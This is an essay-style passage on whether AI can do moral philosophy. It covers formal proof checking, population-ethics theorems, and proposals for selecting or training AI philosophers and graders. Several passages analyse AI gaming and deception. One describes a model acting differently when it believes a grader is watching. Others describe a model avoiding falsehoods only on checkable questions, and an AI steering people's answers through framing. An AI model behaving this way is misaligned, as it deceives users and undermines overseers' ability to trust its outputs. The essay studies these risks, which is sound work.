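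Suppose a friend asks what you think of his terrible novel. Honesty is a reason to tell him the truth, and kindness is a reason not to. When two beliefs about geography conflict, people trust both less until they find the mistake. Queloz argues that when values conflict, as they do here, there may be no mistake. You have to judge which value matters more this time, but the other one still matters. If you tell the truth, you may still regret hurting your friend and feel that you owe him something.

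So if a developer filters a model's moral training data for consistency, the model may learn a tidier morality than the real one. A model also can't fill gaps in its moral knowledge as reliably as gaps in its knowledge of geography. If it knows where most towns are, it can often work out where another one is. But knowing how honesty and kindness compare in one situation is a much poorer guide to how they compare in the next.

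The argument depends on pluralism, which many philosophers reject. Utilitarians treat every value as a form of well-being, and on a Kantian view real duties never conflict. If either view is right, contradictions in ethics remain good evidence of error.

Even if pluralism is true, it weakens the test less than it might seem to. A person can believe without contradiction that honesty counts in favor of telling him and that kindness counts against it. It is much harder to accept that, all things considered, you both should and shouldn't tell him. Pluralism also doesn't justify a verdict that changes when two options swap places.

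Queloz's argument shows how a false moral theory could do well on a test of consistency. A theory on which honesty is the only value contains no conflict between honesty and kindness. If an evaluator counted every conflict between values as an error, this theory would score higher than a more accurate one that included both values.

### What a proof assistant checks

A formal proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. Someone writes the premises, definitions and steps in a formal language. A proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Isabelle, then accepts the proof only if every step obeys the rules of logic, however persuasive the argument sounds.

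Checking can improve even proofs that experts have already published. The economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns whether any voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. *Social Choice Theory in HOL* formalizes several recently published proofs of the theorem and reports opaque steps and missing cases. According to *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover* (2021), counterexamples have disproved several published claims in this field, including Arrow's original statement of his theorem. In population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes and levels of well-being, Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* corrects an apparent problem in one of the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's best-known results.

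A computer can also find that the premises contradict one another. Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, recount that nobody noticed the axioms in the logician Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God were inconsistent until an automated prover discovered it in 2013. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same axioms would also have supported a proof that God doesn't exist.

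Work on Gödel's argument has continued with repaired axioms. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026) checks its theorems in both Isabelle and Lean, and Claude helped write the formal versions. Checking with two independent programs makes a logical error very unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the axioms are true.

### A theorem about happy populations

The best-known results of this kind in ethics concern the Repugnant Conclusion, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named. It holds that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, derives it with three imaginary worlds. Positive numbers stand for lives worth living:

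| World | People and well-being | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | 1 million at 101 and 99 million at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | 100 million at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

The argument has three premises:

1. Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living makes a world better.
2. If two worlds contain the same people, and one has higher total well-being, a higher average and more equality, it is the better one.
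3. If x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z. This property is called transitivity.

A+ is better than A by the first premise, because the original million people each gain a point and the 99 million newcomers have lives worth living. Z is better than A+ by the second premise. Z is therefore better than A by transitivity. The same steps work for any world Z with a higher total than A, however low each person's well-being is.

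The proof doesn't settle how to respond to this result. Parfit was unwilling to accept the conclusion and treated the argument as a paradox. Huemer accepts it and calls it one of the few genuine theorems of ethics. He thinks the contrary intuition is unreliable, partly because people imagine living in each world themselves and partly because nobody can picture very large numbers. The philosopher Larry Temkin has suggested giving up transitivity instead.

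What the proof does is limit which combinations of beliefs are reasonable. In any valid argument,

chance that the conclusion is false ≤ sum of the chances that each premise is false

Someone who is 95% sure that Z is not better than A must therefore have doubts about the three premises, and those doubts must add up to at least 95%, such as 32% for each. Someone with only a 10% doubt about each premise must think it at least 70% likely that Z is better. A person who finds all three premises obvious and the conclusion absurd can tell from the argument alone, without any rating or vote, that they have made a mistake somewhere.

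Other theorems rule out more ways to avoid counterintuitive conclusions. Arrhenius (2000), in *An impossibility theorem for welfarist axiologies*, proves that a theory based only on well-being implies at least one of three such conclusions if it satisfies three reasonable conditions.

### The same paradox in a computer

Parent and Benzmüller put a smaller version of the paradox into Isabelle. It starts with a happy population, A. Adding people with somewhat worse lives gives A+. B is the same size as A+, but everyone in it is equally well off and the average is slightly higher. Three judgments seem plausible: A+ is at least as good as A, B is better than A+, and A is better than B. In the file *Theory mere_addition_opt*, Isabelle derives "False", a contradiction, from these judgments and transitivity. Without transitivity, the software found a small model in which all three judgments hold.

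The result depends on details that an informal argument would probably leave out. In this system, one population is at least as good as another if some of the best possible worlds containing either population contain the first. "Best" can mean that a world is at least as good as every alternative, or only that no alternative is better. These differ when some worlds can't be compared. Parent and Benzmüller tried both meanings with several assumptions about how worlds are ranked:

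| Assumption about the ranking | "Best" means at least as good as every alternative | "Best" means no alternative is better |
|---|---|---|
| None | Consistent | Consistent |
| "Better" never runs in a circle | Consistent | Consistent |
| "Better" is transitive, but "equally good" may not be | Consistent | Contradictory if there are finitely many worlds |
| "At least as good" is transitive | Contradictory | Contradictory if there are finitely many worlds |

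They suggest weakening transitivity as a less drastic alternative to abandoning it. But this may not help much, because *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* shows how to prove impossibility theorems in population ethics without using transitivity.

One person could truthfully report that a computer found the three judgments contradictory, and another could truthfully report that a computer found them consistent. A listener who didn't ask about the assumptions behind each result might believe whichever report came first.

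### Proving the wrong statement

A proof assistant also can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. "There is somebody whom everyone ought to help" is a much stronger claim than "Everyone has somebody they ought to help", but in a formal language the two differ only in the order of two symbols. A model that translated the weaker claim into the stronger one could then prove things that don't follow from the original.

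Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, measured how well different checks catch changes of meaning when mathematical statements are translated into formal language. They used 2,183 pairs of ordinary and formal statements, some with a known change of meaning. Checking that the formal statement was well formed caught 41.2% of the altered statements, and model judges caught 63.3%. Their own method works out what should follow from the original statement and what should imply it, then tests whether the formal version has the same logical relations. It caught 89.6% of the altered statements and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful translations.

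This method would be harder to use in ethics. Lean has a large library of established mathematics for testing what follows from a statement, but philosophers have no agreed library of facts about "better" or "harm". Even in mathematics, context causes trouble. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that requires matching each phrase to its formal counterpart, and reports that matches which depend on context are difficult to recover.

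Language models can try out sets of premises much faster than philosophers, so they may find many new theorems about ethics. But a theorem can be correct and still worthless if a definition already contains the conclusion. Anyone who defines "better" as "having more total well-being" can prove the Repugnant Conclusion in a couple of lines, because population Z has 300 million units of well-being and population A has 100 million. The proof would pass every check but give a doubter no reason to change their mind.

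A proof assistant would reject Mannino's argument about the red and green buttons until someone added the disputed premise that failing to prevent a harm is as bad as causing it. The program would then accept the argument, and a reader impressed by this might be more convinced than before. But the premise would now be stated explicitly, so a critic could find it.

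## Choosing AI philosophers by their record on checkable questions

Somebody still has to decide whether such a premise is true. An AI system might eventually do this better than people can, but its developers would need a way to train it, and everyone else would need a reason to believe it. The writer Michael Dickens objects that the obvious training method, having professional philosophers grade the model's arguments, rewards arguments that sound right to philosophers, whether or not they are correct. His worry applies even to an honest, well-intentioned model, which could arrive at a mistaken ethics, argue for it brilliantly and permanently send civilization down the wrong path.

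Such a model couldn't always avoid the problem by asking people what they think. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith imagines an AI that can predict how a person's answer to a question will change depending on how the AI presents it. The AI would then in effect be choosing the person's answer when it chose how to present the question.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and AI safety, has warned about this problem for years. His *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compares philosophy with drawing hands. Image generators at the time often gave people four or six fingers, partly because few of their training pictures showed hands clearly. Good philosophy is also scarce in training data, and bad philosophy is plentiful. But anyone can spot a sixth finger, and developers can photograph more hands. Image generators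 have since become much better at drawing them. Philosophical mistakes are harder to spot, nobody can quickly produce more good philosophy, and nobody has a clear account of the principles behind it.

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and gradually changing how one does both in response to what one has heard. A model trained on philosophers' grades learns mainly to evaluate. Developers could search for the arguments it scores highest, but they would lose the process by which philosophers improve their own standards. A philosopher who learns that the order of trolley cases affects her verdicts may start to distrust them, but a model trained on her earlier verdicts would keep reproducing the effect. Dai thinks models would struggle to learn this process of revision because it happens inside people's heads.

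In *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?* (2026), Dickens gives a more general reason for pessimism. Once people work out how to study a question formally, as they did in physics and logic, they stop calling it philosophy. Nobody knows how to check answers to the questions that remain, so developers don't know how to train AI to answer them. He therefore expects powerful AI to be worse at philosophy than at skills that are easier to measure.

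### Whether capable AI will be good at philosophy anyway

Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay he wrote as a visiting scholar at Forethought. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Even if they fail, he thinks they will probably get closer than people do.

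His main argument is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection made our ancestors good at reasoning in general, without rewarding them for correct views about the nature of time, and some of their descendants turned out to be good at philosophy. He thinks philosophers now know, for example, that average utilitarianism (the view that the best population is the one with the highest average well-being) is false. Developers will aim at good philosophy more directly than evolution did, so they should get better results. Philosophy also needs few experiments, so it could progress quickly, and advanced AI systems could help invent better ways to train AI philosophers.

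The analogy gives good reason to think that general intelligence can produce philosophical ability. It helps less in recognizing who has that ability, because evolution gave much the same intelligence to people on both sides of every philosophical dispute. Dai, replying to Carlsmith, points out that much of human philosophy must be wrong because people disagree so much. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that better reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more coherent, so a system with the wrong starting points would stay wrong.

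Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the ability by default. He thinks a superintelligence would know how thoughtful people extend their concepts to new cases, and he worries mainly about whether it would reason that way itself. He doesn't assume that ethics has objectively correct answers. If it has none, the goal is for AI to reason in ways that people would endorse on reflection. AI's ethical reasoning wouldn't be much easier to grade in that case, because events would still provide no feedback on it.

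Dai worries more that AI systems could overtake people in most areas while still lagging in philosophy, and that by then it might be too late to stop. A commenter on the hands essay thought people would notice the lag and refuse to hand power to systems they knew were incompetent, as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. But people may not notice without feedback, just as participants in one of Jones and colleagues' experiments kept trusting a model that had repeatedly misled them.

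The same commenter asked why philosophy deserved special attention, since AI could also produce economic policies that look good but are bad. Dai replied that people can probably recover from bad economic policies, but that a mistaken ethics could last much longer if people used AI to make their current values permanent.

### Testing the rules of reasoning

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a way to choose AI philosophers without grading their philosophy. As Bentham's Bulldog describes it, developers would train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. The systems might differ in whether they rely on intuitions about particular cases or on general principles, and in how much complexity they accept to fit the data. Developers would test them all on mathematics, science and forecasting, where they can check the answers.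 They would then ask the best performers about ethics and trust the answers, perhaps combining the views of several systems.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman says AI could extend expert advice to subjects that people now leave to subjective judgment, including history, foreign affairs and philosophy. He argues that progress on such questions is possible because some people already do better than others, for instance at forecasting. But moral philosophers have no track record like a forecaster's, so anyone who adopts the proposal has to assume that the rules that work best on checkable questions also work best on questions that can't be checked.

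A good record on checkable questions doesn't establish that a model is reliable on moral ones, because the same record is compatible with any moral accuracy from 0% to 100%. Suppose a model answers 95% of checkable questions correctly and, unknown to anyone, 80% of yes-or-no moral questions. A second model could give identical answers to the checkable questions and the opposite answer to every moral one. It would also have a record of 95%, but it would be right on only 20% of the moral questions.

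Careful reasoning might seem bound to help at least a little, but whether it does depends on the starting assumptions. Suppose the answer to each moral question depends on one assumption, such as whether pain matters equally whoever feels it, and on some reasoning from that assumption. A mistake in either reverses the answer, and mistakes in both cancel out. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, then

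moral accuracy = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *a*)

where *r* is the chance that the reasoning is correct and *a* is the chance that the assumption is. The table compares a careful model with a careless one:

| How often the assumption is right | Moral accuracy if reasoning is 95% reliable | Moral accuracy if reasoning is 70% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 23% | 38% |

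When the assumptions are usually wrong, the careful model does worse because it follows them more faithfully. Tests in mathematics and science mostly measure *r* and reveal little about *a*.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that morality may require the right intuitions, but he hopes training will supply them. For example, people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture it, and a superintelligence presumably wouldn't. This would remove some errors, but handling enormous numbers perfectly may not be enough to determine whether a vast population of barely happy people is better than a small, very happy one.

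A reader commenting on the essay at Forethought suggested that developers could also ask whether each system's rules seem plausible for philosophy in their own right. A reply proposed adding philosophical questions that people already answer confidently, such as whether intense, pointless pain is bad. Most models would agree that it is. Such questions could expose a badly broken system, but utilitarians and Kantians would both pass. Harder questions would distinguish them only by favoring whichever theory the examiners already held.

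How much Shulman's method gains depends on how closely the two kinds of accuracy go together. Suppose there are ten sets of rules, whose moral accuracy averages 60% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If both kinds of accuracy are roughly normal, choosing the set with the best checkable record gives

expected moral accuracy = 60% + 15.4 points × correlation

A correlation of 0.6 would raise it to about 69%, zero would leave it at 60%, and −0.3 would lower it to about 55%. Nobody can measure this correlation without knowing the correct answers to ethical questions.

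The indirect evidence is mixed. Newer models are better at checkable problems and also match experts' ratings of philosophical criticism more closely, though special training in checkable reasoning seems to improve the match little. A commenter on Dickens's essay had expected models' skill in mathematics to carry over to formal philosophy, but found them surprisingly bad at it, even at following arguments and inventing proofs. The commenter suspected that training data contains little bad mathematical reasoning but a huge amount of bad philosophical reasoning. This is one person's experience, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, skill at checkable problems would carry over to philosophy less well, and Shulman's proposal depends on that skill carrying over.

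### Graders that train better graders

Bentham's Bulldog also describes an "escalating ladder", in which human philosophers would grade models until one was somewhat better at philosophy than they are. That model would grade the next generation, and each generation would then grade the one after it. The graders would judge the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agreed with the conclusion.

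The ladder works only if graders can recognize philosophy better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they usually can, since it is easier to see that Derek Parfit was doing very good philosophy than to write at his level. A reader at Forethought replied that this wasn't at all obvious. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought's podcast, also doubted that AI systems could evaluate one another well enough for the ladder to work.

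Checking an answer is much easier than finding one when a grader can inspect each step separately, as in a mathematical proof. Checking can be much harder in chess, where confirming that a move is best means working through the opponent's replies, much as a player would to find it. Philosophy is often closer to chess, because a good argument has to survive the best objections, and the grader may have to come up with those objections. Readers who recognize Parfit's quality today also benefit from decades of other philosophers' reactions.

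Mistakes would also pass from one generation of models to the next. Suppose the human graders slightly overrate arguments that sound balanced. The first model learns to sound balanced, and probably learns to reward balance when it becomes the grader. As in the retelling chains, a small bias in the same direction at each step adds up, and later generations would have no outside standard to correct the error. Adelstein and Moorhouse discussed the similar risk that rejecting conclusions people find weird could lock in a mediocre morality. Many moral views that now seem obvious would once have seemed weird.

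Telling graders to ignore whether they agree doesn't solve this and creates another difficulty. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ideal Kantian might be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian. In that case, the ladder could produce increasingly skillful defenders of both views. He hopes that sufficiently skilled philosophers would eventually find the truth, as biologists did with the theory of evolution, although biologists also had fossils as evidence.

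### Agreement among models

If AI systems trained in different ways reach the same conclusion, their agreement might be evidence for it. Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting them where they agree and staying uncertain about the rest. This assumes that the systems would rarely make the same mistakes.

Suppose five models are each right on 70% of yes-or-no moral questions. If they err independently, a unanimous answer is right almost 99% of the time. Now suppose that on one question in five, their shared training texts lead every model to the same wrong answer. On the other questions they err independently, and each is right 87.5% of the time, so each is still right on 70% overall. A unanimous answer is now right only 67% of the time, slightly less often than a single model's answer, because the models always agree on the questions where they share an error.

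Using more models makes unanimity a worse guide. If twenty models all agreed, their answer would be right only about 22% of the time. A majority vote among the original five would still raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, but adding more models could never raise it above 80%.

Models share habits of this kind, such as the mystical style most of them used when Papadopoulos and colleagues asked them for self-spreading messages. Giving models different rules of reasoning, as Shulman proposes, would make the errors that come from those rules more independent, but not the errors that come from the texts the models learned from.

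A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* proposed a more cautious way to use agreement. Researchers would build better and better models of philosophical reasoning and check whether the models kept agreeing with one another and with people who had time to think in protected conditions. It would be enough for most of the models to find a proposed action acceptable and not disastrous, even if their answers differed.

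Dai objected that all the models might fail on entire classes of philosophical problems that nobody had thought to test because nobody yet knew they existed. He considered the plan much riskier than either of two alternatives. One was to understand philosophy at least as well as people now understand mathematics or science. The other was to put excellent thinkers in a safe, productive environment and let them work without time pressure.

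Dai's objection applies mainly to treating agreement among models as permission to act. Disagreement is more informative because it usually means at least one model is wrong. Researchers could use it to find questions on which they shouldn't yet rely on any model.

### Penalizing persuasive falsehoods

Dickens has sketched a way to train models to be better at finding the truth than at persuading people. A model makes an argument and usually gets a reward if people approve of it, but it gets a penalty if developers can prove that what people approved of was false. This is meant to teach the model not to persuade people of falsehoods, even on questions where nobody can catch it. Dickens doubts that the method would work, and isn't sure whether it would reduce risk or increase it.

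A model might learn to avoid falsehoods only where developers can check. Suppose a convincing but false argument loses five points if the question is checkable and earns one point if it isn't. If 30% of questions are checkable and the model can't distinguish them from the rest, such arguments lose an average of 0.8 points (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5), so training discourages them. If the model can distinguish them, it can avoid false arguments on the checkable questions and still earn a point for each one on the rest, however large the penalty is.

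An AI system could often easily tell checkable questions from uncheckable ones, since a question about prime numbers looks nothing like a question about duties to future generations. The late version of o3 in Højmark and colleagues' experiments already behaved differently depending on what it believed its grader wanted. Shulman's proposal faces the same difficulty, because a system could follow excellent rules on test questions and different ones elsewhere. It could do this without intending to deceive, because training may never have corrected its habits on questions without known answers.

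Checkable questions from philosophy itself would be harder for a model to tell apart from uncheckable ones. Impossibility theorems, which show that a set of plausible principles can't all be true, are the best source. A model could argue about whether some principles are compatible without knowing that its graders already had a proof.

Dickens asked Claude to write new theorems of this kind and got three, none of which impressed him much. The first showed that being uncertain about which moral theory is right doesn't avoid Arrhenius's theorem about populations, which Dickens thought was fairly obvious. The second followed directly from a definition, and the third was a special case of a theorem the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. Claude noticed the problems with the second and third proofs without anyone pointing them out, which is some evidence of the honesty that such a test would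 look for.

This was a quick trial, and Dickens expects models to become useful at writing such proofs. He doesn't expect them to be good at the next step, deciding whether to give up one of the principles or accept the conclusion.
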